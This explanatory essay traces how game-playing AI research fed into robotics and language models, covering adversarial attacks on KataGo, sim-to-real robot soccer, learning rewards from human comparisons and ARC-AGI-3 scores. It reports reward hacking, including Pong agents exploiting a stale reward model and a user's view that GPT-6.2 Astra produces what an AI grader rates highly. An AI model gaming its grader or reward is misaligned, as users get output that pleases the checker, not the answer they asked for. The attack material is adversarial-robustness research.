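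Their first attack led KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. It worked mainly when KataGo played without search, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The second was much harder to fix. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

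The attacker beat KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it stronger than any human player. When KataGo used 10 million simulations, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among highly skilled players of games like Go. Self-play had not exposed the weakness because no copy of KataGo played like the attacker.

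People can use the ring attack without access to KataGo's network or months of computing. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in over 90% of games. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat anyone. The attack also worked for people against several other Go programs.

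In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on positions with the attack under way, using them in about 0.08% of its self-play games. The original attacker soon lost almost every game, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses and broke all of them:

| Defense | Result against a newly trained attacker |
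|---|---|
| Wu's practice positions, extended through May 2024 | The attacker won 56% of games at 65,536 simulations per move |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | The attacker won 42% at 65,536 simulations |
| A different kind of network, a vision transformer, in place of the convolutional one | The attacker won 78% at 65,536 simulations |

Wu had suspected that the small filters of convolutional networks caused the weakness, but in the third result a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, was vulnerable to the same attack. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since an agent that only plays opponents like itself has little reason to explore positions they would all avoid. They inferred this from ruling out one alternative and did not test it.

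The defenses did make attacks take more computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so more efficient ways of finding attacks would allow much more defensive training. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training with a varied population of opponents. AlphaStar's exploiters already served this purpose in StarCraft, but DeepMind had to train nine of them alongside the three agents it wanted.

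## What game research passed on to robots and language models

Research on games can be useful elsewhere in three ways. A skill learned in a simulated game may work on a real machine, a training method first tried on games may work on other tasks, and games may be a good way to test systems built for other purposes. There is now at least one well-documented case of each.

### A soccer player trained in simulation

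Kohl and Stone's robot dogs learned to walk on real hardware because nobody had an accurate simulator for them. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind project in which a humanoid robot trained entirely in simulation, then played on a real pitch without further training.

The robot, a Robotis OP3, is 51 cm tall, weighs 3.5 kg and has 20 motorized joints. Two of them play against each other on a 5-by-4-meter pitch. A neural network sets a target angle for every joint 40 times a second. It has to produce each step, turn and kick itself, whereas Stone's keepers only had to choose between holding and passing.

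The agents failed to learn all of this at once. When they received rewards only for goals, they learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. When Haarnoja and colleagues added rewards for moving forward and a penalty for lying on the ground, the agents got up and then stood still. The team therefore first trained two separate networks. One learned to score against an opponent that fell over almost at once. The other learned to get up by passing through three poses from the robot's ready-made get-up program.

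A third network then imitated whichever of the two suited the situation. Once it did well enough, it stopped imitating and learned from reward alone, playing against earlier copies of itself. When Haarnoja and colleagues tested their agents against six fixed opponents, the agents trained through self-play did, surprisingly, slightly better than agents that had trained against those same six.

Robot soccer's influence on the deep Q-network is hard to establish, but Haarnoja and colleagues write that RoboCup inspired their task. They also thank Riedmiller for comments on the paper.

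### Changing the physics during training

In 1997 Asada and his co-authors objected that a simulator's designer has to decide how much a wheel slips, with no justification for any particular value. Domain randomization avoids choosing a single value by drawing properties such as the friction of the floor at random from a range at the start of each simulated practice episode. Whiteson and colleagues had recommended something similar for testing learning methods, since an agent cannot rely on a detail that keeps changing.

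In an invented example, three ways of walking earn different scores, a robot that slips earns 0, and every friction value in the range is equally likely.

| Gait | Friction always 0.8 | Friction 0.5 to 1.0 | Friction 0.1 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, slips below 0.75 | 10 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Moderate, slips below 0.4 | 8 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Shuffle, never slips | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With friction fixed at 0.8, the robot learns the fast gait and falls on any real floor that is a little smoother. The middle range favors the moderate gait. The widest range favors the shuffle, which always works but is slow. Haarnoja and colleagues varied only a few properties because they wanted to avoid this excess of caution:

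- the friction of the floor, from 0.5 to 1.0
- the zero point of each joint, by up to 2.9 degrees
- the position and tilt of the motion sensor, by up to 5 mm and 2 degrees
- an extra weight of up to 0.5 kg, a seventh of the robot's own, somewhere on the torso
- a delay of 10 to 50 milliseconds in what the robot perceives

The simulator also pushed the robot every one to three seconds. Agents trained without random physics and pushes fell over every step or two on the real robot and could not score. This is strong evidence that the combination mattered, but it does not show how much each part contributed.

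The team also made the simulator more accurate by driving a real motor with a known load, recording how it moved, and adjusting the simulated motor until it moved the same way. Two terms in the reward protected the hardware. One penalized high forces in the knees, where hard kicks and steps had been breaking the gears. The other rewarded staying upright, because leaning forward was faster in simulation but often made the real robot fall.

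### Gains over scripted movements

The OP3 comes with scripted movements for walking, turning, kicking and getting up. Haarnoja and colleagues tuned the walking and turning on a real robot by trying many combinations of step length, step angle and timing, then compared them with the learned policy.

| | Scripted, real robot | Learned, real robot | Learned, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (meters per second) | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
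| Turning speed (degrees per second) | 41 | 163 | 183 |
| Time to get up (seconds) | 2.52 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Ball speed, kick from standing (meters per second) | 2.07 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Ball speed, kick with a run-up | – | 2.77 | – |

With the learned policy, the robot walked nearly three times as fast and turned four times as fast. It leaned into its steps, pushed off from the edges of its feet, and turned by pivoting on one corner of a foot, a movement that would be hard to program by hand.

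The scripted movements were a fairly weak baseline, however. Another group had optimized a walking program of the kind that leading RoboCup teams use, and their simulated OP3 walked at 0.45 meters per second and turned at 115 degrees per second. The learned policy walked about a quarter faster and turned about two fifths faster. Even this comparison is rough, since the simulated robot had unrealistically strong motors.

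In a separate test, the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds. It succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on the real pitch. With so few attempts, chance alone could produce a gap that large, so the true drop in performance on the real robot may be smaller or larger.

Fourteen cameras around the pitch tracked everything and sent the positions to the robots, so they did not have to find the ball themselves. The learned behavior was so sensitive to battery charge that each charge lasted only five to ten minutes of play, and the hip joints gradually loosened. A robot with a different body would need its own simulator and training.

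Later systems included perception again. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) trained a humanoid in simulation to kick a ball into a goal using its own camera. The simulator varied the ball's weight, friction and bounce, and made the ground slightly uneven although the real field was flat. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) addressed unreliable sensors, and *DAVIS* (2026) used depth images, which record how far away each point is.

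In some of this work, people still divide the task into stages. *Learning Soccer Shooting Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) splits shooting into three. The robot first learns to copy recorded human kicks, then to fit the kick to the ball's position, and finally to cope with real physics. The robot can also kick a moving ball. Stone and Veloso's layered learning followed the same plan, and its main limitation remains, which is that somebody has to choose the stages.

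### Learning a reward from comparisons

Soccer and Atari games come with a reward. Most useful tasks do not, and nobody knows how to write a formula that tells a robot how well it has scrambled an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare short video clips of an agent's behavior, and trained a network to work out a reward from their choices. Three processes run at the same time:

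1. The agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that a second network, the reward model, predicts.
2. The program shows a person two clips of one or two seconds each. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or says they cannot be compared.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.

The reward model gives every moment a number. If the numbers in clip 1 add up to R₁ and those in clip 2 add up to R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is:

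e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If clip 1 has a total of 3 and clip 2 has a total of 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses clip 1 is 88%. If the person chooses clip 2, training lowers the first total and raises the second. Chess ratings work the same way, and a gap of 1.15 between two clips' totals corresponds to 200 rating points. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, so the prediction never goes above 95%.

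People took three to five seconds to make each comparison of the agent's behavior, and spent between half an hour and five hours on a whole task. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did. On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one that learned from the true reward.

The results on Atari were more mixed. Christiano and colleagues used the seven games of the first deep Q-network paper, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a car race, it did better than an agent that learned from the score. The score rewards only passing another car, which an agent exploring at random rarely does. People also rewarded getting closer to other cars. Each game had only one run with real people, so these results are imprecise.

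The method also worked for behavior that had no score. After 900 comparisons, in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips and land upright.

### How a learned reward differs from a game score

| | Game score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Rules that the game's designers wrote | A network's estimate of what people prefer |
| During training | Stays the same | Changes as new comparisons arrive |
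| Cost | Free on every frame | Somebody's time |
| Range | Whatever the game counts | Anything people can recognize when they see it |
| Typical failure | Points come apart from what the researcher wanted, as in the boat race where the agent circled for targets | The estimate is wrong in situations that nobody has judged |

Christiano and colleagues deliberately produced the last kind of failure by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. The early clips came from an untrained agent, so the reward model was trained only on a beginner's mistakes. As the agent improves, it reaches situations where the reward model's predictions are unreliable, and reinforcement learning steers it toward behavior whose predicted reward is too high. Asking people for new comparisons throughout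 training corrects many of these errors.

The researchers could see that the Pong agents had gone wrong because they had access to the score, which they had hidden from the agents. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gives this as a reason for using the games. Unlike answers to questions, the games have a true score, which allows an objective check. It also lets a program stand in for the human judge by always choosing the clip that earned more points.

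### From video clips to written answers

OpenAI applied the method to language models, and in 2022 used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. It first trained the model to imitate answers written by people. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same question, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers with a higher predicted reward. People judged answers instead of clips, and the model's actions were choices of the next word or part of a word instead of joystick movements.

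Human evaluators preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was trained by imitation as well as reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement.

InstructGPT drew directly on game research. Christiano and Leike were among its researchers, and it used the same learning algorithm as OpenAI Five, proximal policy optimization, which OpenAI had introduced in 2017 with tests on simulated robots and Atari games. Its training also penalized the model for drifting too far from an earlier version that had imitated people, much as AlphaStar's training penalized moving too far from human play. In both cases the penalty keeps the agent close to what people have done, which for a language model is also where the reward model is most reliable.

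### Rewards for answers a computer can check

When a computer can check the answer, researchers don't need to estimate the reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that practiced on mathematics and programming problems. Simple rules rewarded it for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required form. During training, its success rate on a demanding American high-school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to 71%.

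DeepSeek kept the exact reward used in game research but gave up the search. It had tried Monte Carlo tree search, modeled on AlphaZero, but a piece of text has vastly more possible continuations than a Go position has legal moves. The company also could not train a network to judge half-finished solutions well enough to guide the search.

The same approach works for agents that act over many steps. A programming agent receives a software project with a bug, edits files and runs commands, and earns a reward if the project's tests pass. This training has become a main part of how leading models are built. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to advances in pre-training (text prediction), together with reinforcement learning and alignment.

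*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, says a field can be automated this way only if the model already knows the field well and there is an exact test of whether a result is right. Such tests are expensive to build. Atari researchers got theirs from game companies, but AI developers now have to make or buy most of their own. They then train one network on all the tasks together, which the deep Q-network's designers did not attempt.

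A model trained to satisfy a grader can still fail to do what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user asked for. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one experienced user's impression, but the behavior he describes resembles the boat race.

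### ARC-AGI-3 and games nobody has seen

The foundation's benchmark, also called ARC-AGI-3, uses games to test models that companies built for other work. The foundation's own studio made 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most five keys, an undo key and the option of selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move.

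Unlike the Atari games, which came from an independent party, these were written by the foundation itself. But it kept 110 of them private and made those different from the public ones. It avoided words, numbers and resemblances to existing games. Except on the easy first level, random play was not supposed to succeed more than once in 10,000 tries.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs at first sight:

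level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among the testers who finished the level. If it is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count more, with weights from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. An agent that matches the human figure on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck earns (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 15%.

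ARC-AGI-3 counts actions from the first encounter, which also defeats programs like the Brute. The Brute beat many Atari games by replaying the best sequence of actions it had found. ARC-AGI-3's games are just as predictable as the original Atari ones, but every attempt to find a good sequence lowers the score.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. These two results measure different things. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* counts a game as solvable if at least two of its ten testers beat it on their only attempt. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

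The gap was still enormous. An agent that was as efficient as people but finished only the easy first level of every game would have scored 6.7%.

### What the rise to 100% measures

The scores of OpenAI's models on the private games show how quickly the gap closed.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
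| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 100% appears in the results table that ARC Prize publishes, and Mowshowitz quotes its figure of 70.3% for the standard setup.

The two setups differ in what the model keeps between turns. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI found that the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the record grew long, its oldest moves. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

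Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 more than the amount of reasoning did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning set to "none", and 62.7% in the standard setup with reasoning at the maximum. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two setups.

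Which setup is fairer depends on the question. The standard one treats all companies' models alike, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should succeed in it. The adapted one is closer to how people use the models, and human testers also remember the game between moves. Better memory cannot explain the whole rise, because the score in the standard setup also rose from 0.2% to 70.3% in eight months.

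The formula somewhat exaggerates how fast scores rose. Halving the number of actions quadruples a level's score until the agent reaches the human figure. ARC Prize also found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people, so a modest improvement in understanding can raise many scores from near 0 to near 100%. The foundation had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the human figure on 96% of levels in the adapted setup.

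Practice on similar games could also be part of the explanation. Keeping the games secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but a company can generate huge numbers of similar ones and train on those. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own numbering of colors in its reasoning, although the question did not mention it. OpenAI has not published what its models trained on, so outsiders cannot tell how much they practiced this way for ARC-AGI-3.

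GPT-6 Astra's notes are evidence that it did more than repeat memorized play. It recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game, and used these notes to plan several moves ahead. When it had a programming tool, it wrote its own search programs, and in a maze game with moving guards it checked its predictions against what happened. Newell and Simon had admitted that nobody understood how a system could come up with its own states and operators for a new problem, but GPT-6 Astra did so in many small games.

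Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbols, saw this as a vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks. ARC Prize itself doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have definite goals.

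The score also leaves out cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for the 55 games in the test, or about $340 per game. Human testers received about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### Text prediction owed little to games

Language models got most of their ability from predicting text, which involves no reward, opponent or game. The model reads a passage and guesses the next piece of a word, and training raises the probability of the piece that comes next in the original. The transformer, the network design behind these models, came out of machine translation research in 2017. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, scores on most benchmarks then rose for years simply because companies used more text and computing.

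OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 to predict text took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, while the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60, less than 2% as much. Reinforcement learning runs have grown since then, but they still need to start from a model that already knows a great deal. R1-Zero could learn from its successes because it solved some of the problems when training began, whereas a network with random weights would almost never write a correct solution.

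Text prediction has its own limits. In March 2026, models without training in reasoning still did poorly on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, where the leading reasoning models now score 98.5%. Some of the advance in reasoning also came from language research. In 2022 researchers found that models answer better if asked to write out their steps first, which requires no reinforcement learning.

Game research contributed a well-tested learning algorithm and a working method for learning a reward from human judgments, though these also had other roots. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula for turning comparisons into scores in 1952, and researchers had been training simple agents on human ratings since at least 2011. Language researchers could have combined the parts without Atari, but they would have needed some other task with a known score to find out that a learned reward can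 go wrong when people stop giving feedback.

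## How researchers came to the field: what careers show

Methods also spread when the people who know them change jobs. Several of the researchers behind the Atari and StarCraft programs had earlier built soccer robots or made video games, but that doesn't prove that soccer or games brought them into AI. Publications can show that someone took part in RoboCup, but usually only that person can say whether it changed the direction of their work. Finding out whether participants would have gone into AI anyway requires comparing them with similar people who never took part.

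### Stone, Bowling and Riedmiller

Peter Stone gives robot soccer the most credit. In Sony AI's *Sights on AI* (2023), he recalls spending his first year as a doctoral student on planning, without any learning or a robot to carry out the plans. In the summer of 1994, he came across robot soccer at the AAAI conference in Seattle and liked the idea of agents that make decisions in the world. He started reading about reinforcement learning, then a minor part of AI, because it deals with such agents.

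Stone's account comes closest to a symbolic researcher explaining what drew him away from symbolic AI. He wanted an agent that acted, though he did not say that planning was a mistake. His account concerns research rather than a course. The first RoboCup took place three years later, so the idea of robot soccer changed his direction before the tournament existed. His later work on layered learning, keepaway and walking robot dogs fits this account. By 2025 he was a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and chief scientist of Sony AI (ACM, 2025).

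Michael Bowling went from soccer robots to Atari games. According to the University of Alberta's *Michael Bowling, PhD*, he took all three of his degrees at Carnegie Mellon, where Stone and Veloso built their teams. He finished a doctorate on multiagent learning in 2003 and was "extensively involved" in RoboCup. At Alberta he started the Arcade Learning Environment and led a poker group, whose program DeepStack beat professionals at a two-player form of Texas hold'em in 2016. Bowling does not say that soccer led him to Atari, though his work on soccer and poker seems linked by the problem of learning against opponents.

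Amii, where Bowling is a fellow, calls the Atari platform instrumental in establishing deep reinforcement learning as a subfield, but Bowling said on Amii's podcast that he "wasn't really trying to change RL research" and only wanted to use the games in his own research.

Martin Riedmiller worked on reinforcement learning before he took up robot soccer. In Outgrow's *Marketer of the Month Podcast with Martin Riedmiller*, he says that he discovered neural networks toward the end of his studies through *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a 1986 work that revived interest in them. He wrote a master's thesis on a fast way to train networks, then a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning. On the podcast TalkRL, he says he then entered RoboCup because others were competing with different methods, so he could prove that his worked on more than small mazes. The abstract of his 2016 RoboCup keynote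 also gives testing machine learning as the team's original goal.

Riedmiller told TalkRL that few people cared about reinforcement learning when he was winning at robot soccer, and that he had trouble getting papers into conferences. DeepMind later approached him, and he joined the Atari project while on sabbatical from a professorship in Freiburg. He says he contributed his experience with neural fitted Q iteration. This makes it more likely that some of the deep Q-network's design came through him, though he was describing his own part about ten years later.

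At least one of Riedmiller's soccer colleagues ended up doing the same kind of work. Riedmiller lists Roland Hafner among those who led the Brainstormers' wheeled-robot team with him. The two wrote a 2022 paper with 29 others on using reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor. The controller learned in simulation and issued 10,000 commands a second to 19 coils.

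### Vinyals, Hassabis and Silver

Oriol Vinyals was a serious StarCraft player before he had much programming experience. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Oriol Vinyals*, he says he played almost professionally in Spain from about 1998 until he started university. Ars Technica's *Skynet meets the Swarm* reports that he had been the best player in Spain and one of the top 16 in Europe. His skill made him a useful practice opponent for Overmind, his Berkeley team's program.

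Overmind ran largely on hand-written rules, such as attacking when it had more than three units and retreating when the enemy had more. The blogger darkmuck (2011), in *How Berkley Won The Starcraft A.I. Competition*, quotes Dan Klein, the group's leader, as saying that every concept in his introductory AI course turned up in StarCraft and in their program. The material in such a course was therefore useful for building a game program, but Klein's remark is not evidence that the course brought anyone into the field, and Vinyals was already a doctoral student.

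Vinyals then went to Google Brain, Google's deep learning group in California, where he worked on language, including machine translation. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, and the two groups met for a series of talks. Because DeepMind was working on games, Vinyals spoke about Overmind. He recalls that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, told him afterward that it was perhaps a bit early, and suggested that he come to DeepMind and do it again with deep reinforcement learning. Vinyals moved in 2016, when he thought it was probably impossible for a neural network to play the full game by itself.

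Vinyals is the best-documented case of a game leading to a research job, but he was already an established researcher when StarCraft got him onto one project. His work on language had given him the deep learning expertise that the project also needed.

Hassabis came from the games industry. *Demis Hassabis*, a biography from the Cambridge research center LCFI, credits him with designing and programming the hit game Theme Park at 17, though Peter Molyneux, who ran the studio, is usually named as its lead designer. After Cambridge University, Hassabis founded the games company Elixir Studios and then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, worked with him at Elixir before leaving for a doctorate at the University of Alberta on reinforcement learning in Go.

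The founders' years in the games industry probably had something to do with DeepMind's choice of games as a testbed. But Hassabis had also studied memory and imagination in the brain, and it is unclear from his biography whether that research or his work on games did more to bring him to AI. Go's appeal as a research problem may have been enough to draw Silver to the field.

### Other ways into the field

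Interviews mostly cover people who became well known, so a paper's author list gives a fairer sample. The deep Q-network paper in *Nature* had 19 authors, and apparently only Riedmiller had worked on robot soccer. The first two authors, Volodymyr Mnih and Koray Kavukcuoglu, had written doctoral theses on neural networks for images, and Alex Graves was known for work on speech and handwriting. Hassabis was one of several who had come through neuroscience.

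By this count, one author in 19 came from soccer research. This suggests that image recognition was the more common route to this result, which fits the network's design. However, the count does not measure how much each person contributed, and one famous paper is a very small sample.

Soccer and Atari research are also linked through co-authors. Bowling wrote the paper on the Atari platform with Bellemare and Veness, who also wrote the *Nature* paper with Riedmiller. That puts Bowling and Riedmiller, both former soccer researchers, two steps apart. Reinforcement learning was a small field then, and many pairs of researchers would have been about as close, so the link shows little more than that the groups knew each other's work.

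Citation counts are even less help in tracing how researchers came to the field. When Lex Fridman introduced Vinyals in 2019 as having over 39,000 citations, DeepMind's main AlphaStar paper had not yet come out, so nearly all of those citations were for other work. The total is strong evidence of his influence on deep learning, but it doesn't show how StarCraft shaped his career.

Pete Wurman, who leads game research at Sony AI, came to the field by a more roundabout route, which he says he "certainly didn't predict". In Sony AI's *Sights on AI* (2025), he describes how he took a degree in mechanical engineering at MIT, wrote educational software for some years, earned a doctorate in computer science and took a university post. In 2004, Mick Mountz, a former MIT roommate, came to him with an idea for warehouse robots. They founded Kiva Systems with Raffaello D'Andrea, and Amazon bought the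 company in 2012. Wurman then joined Cogitai, a small reinforcement learning company, and later helped set up Sony AI, where his team built a racing program for the game Gran Turismo.

Kiva is also the usual example of what RoboCup has produced. Stone told ACM that Kiva's founders credit the contest with helping to inspire their designs for fleets of warehouse robots. Wurman recalls the company starting as a roommate's proposal and does not mention RoboCup. The two accounts are compatible, because another founder, D'Andrea, had led Cornell University's championship robot soccer team and could have brought ideas from the contest.

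### Who gives interviews, and what they remember

Sony AI and Amii publish interviews with their own staff, and podcasts generally invite people whose work succeeded, so students who spent two years on a robot soccer team and then went to work for a bank don't get interviewed. Even if every well-known researcher had played video games as a child, that would be weak evidence that games led them to the field, because so many people their age played too. Vinyals is a stronger case because very few people reached his level as a player.

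In *Where are they now*, RoboCup Junior Australia asks former competitors what they are doing now so that it can display their stories at competitions. It says it hopes the stories will inspire students and give them an idea of where RoboCup can lead, so the collection will naturally underrepresent people for whom it led nowhere.

People also get details wrong, or simplify them. Vinyals first dated the start of the StarCraft project to 2015, then corrected himself to 2014 in the next sentence. When the host of TalkRL suggested the target network was the main difference between the deep Q-network and Riedmiller's earlier method, Riedmiller agreed and called it the big innovation needed to make the system work. The 2013 version had worked without one, so it would be fairer to say that the target network considerably improved a system that already worked.

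Stone's story also varies a little. He told Sony AI that he had worked on planning before he came across robot soccer. In Engadget's *After 25 years, we still don't see bicycle kicks at the RoboCup*, he says that RoboCup's vision inspired his early research on planning and machine learning. He may simply have kept working on planning after 1994, but the Engadget account credits robot soccer for an interest he already had.

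Engadget's *Berkeley Overmind AI wins the 2010 StarCraft AI competition* reports that Overmind eventually beat Vinyals during practice, but he and his co-authors later wrote in the AlphaStar paper that contest programs had never beaten even strong amateurs. Perhaps they did not count practice games, or did not consider Vinyals a strong amateur because he had given up competing years earlier. He still had some of his skill in 2011, when he easily beat Skynet, that year's winning program.

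Stone and Riedmiller's shared memory that reinforcement learning was unpopular when they took it up is more convincing. They worked in different countries and on different teams, and neither gains much by backing up the other's account. The small number of papers on the subject at the time also supports them. Its unpopularity means that neither man can have chosen it for an easy career.

### Counting participants

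A survey of everyone who took part in RoboCup would avoid the problem of interviewing only people who succeeded, but RoboCup participants have been hard to survey. For *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics* (2023), researchers sent a questionnaire to RoboCup's general mailing list and the lists of all its leagues, and 39 people completed it. With 39 answers, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, even if the respondents were a random sample, which they probably were not. The questions were about the challenges of humanoid robotics and the 2050 goal, not careers.

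RoboCupJunior, the division for schoolchildren, should be the best place to look, because its participants have not yet chosen a profession. But according to a call for volunteers on a RoboCup mailing list, for a study funded by the RoboCup Federation, the evidence of its effect was still anecdotal and came mainly from organizers, mentors, teachers and participants. Researchers seldom follow participants after they leave such competitions, according to the same call.

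The best numbers concern a different organization, FIRST (For Inspiration and Recognition of Science and Technology), which runs robotics contests for schoolchildren in the United States and elsewhere. *Impacts of After-School Robotics Programming on STEM Interests and Attitudes* (2018) describes a Brandeis University study that followed 822 participants and 451 comparison students. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. After ten years, 922 people, or 72% of the original sample, completed the survey, according to the university's *FIRST Longitudinal Study*. The table shows some results from the *FIRST Longitudinal Study Final Report*.

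| | FIRST participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Work in a STEM field, broadly defined | 63% | 42% |
| Say that working in a STEM field is important to them | 71% | 35% |
| Want to use their STEM skills (people not working in STEM) | 84% | 63% |

The gap in employment is 21 percentage points, which is large for an after-school activity. If the two groups were otherwise alike, 42 of every 63 participants who went into STEM would have done so anyway, and the contest would account for the other 21, or a third. Anyone who interviewed only the 63 would probably hear from many of them that robotics had led them into STEM.

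The true effect may be smaller. The researchers matched the comparison students to the participants and measured everyone's attitudes at the start, but they did not assign children to robotics at random. Those who signed up may have been keener in ways that a questionnaire does not detect. Former participants who left science may also have been less willing to answer a survey ten years later. However, Brandeis University found that participants' interest and attitudes had risen more since the start than those of the comparison group, and that the difference was consistently larger for girls and women, which initial enthusiasm alone would not fully explain.

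These figures also cover every kind of technical work, from nursing software to bridge design, so they do not measure how many participants went into AI research. Most of RoboCup's university-level contestants have already chosen computing or engineering, so a contest is more likely to affect their choice of specialty than their choice of field.

AIhub's *Interview with Roberto Figueiredo* (2023) describes a computer science graduate who did a bachelor's project related to RoboCup, joined a master's course in robotics and was planning a thesis on humanoid robots. Figueiredo recalls leaving every RoboCup thinking about what to do next. The contest influenced all three choices, each within a subject Figueiredo was already studying.

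Games have attracted students in a similar way. Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research in Cambridge led Project Malmo, a platform for AI experiments inside the building game Minecraft. She told Microsoft Research (2018) that people had used it for class projects, and that the team aimed its competitions at students with some experience of machine learning. She did not say how many of them continued.

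Team counts can also be misleading. UT Austin Villa, the University of Texas team, competed in a division that grew from four teams in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Most of that growth may not have come from new people, because the organizers had merged two leagues and many teams had adopted the same commercial robot.

### What a student team learns

UT Austin Villa's 2026 team had three doctoral students and three undergraduates, and was led by Stone and Joydeep Biswas. One of the doctoral students, Zifan Xu, was writing a dissertation on learning varied motor skills by reinforcement learning. *On the Road to RoboCup 2026 with UT Austin Villa* (Davidson, 2026) describes how Xu's group trained a robot to get the ball moving toward the goal. The robot learned to kick with the inner side of its foot, which nobody had programmed. Xu explains that the front of the foot is rounded, which makes it hard to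 control where the ball goes, while the inner side is flatter.

Besides kicking, the robot has to find the ball in its camera image with an object-detection model, work out where the ball is on the field, locate itself from markings such as the center circle, and get up when it falls. The students programmed the coordination between the three players in advance, and nobody may intervene during a half.

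Irving (2026) reports in *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* that the team finished fourth. Much of what the students learned came from things that went wrong. They had tested with two robots on a small field at home. In Incheon they needed three and had to borrow one, which had different cameras and a different version of the built-in software. They spent much of the first two days adapting their code. The field was also larger, so the robots had more trouble finding the ball and working out where they were.

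The students' rule for indirect free kicks told the robot to pass to a teammate, and it kept trying to pass when no teammate was on the field. Someone had left out a condition, as a STRIPS programmer might. The students concluded that more testing in simulation would have caught such errors before the trip. They also found that their striker took so long to line up a shot that defenders had time to block it.

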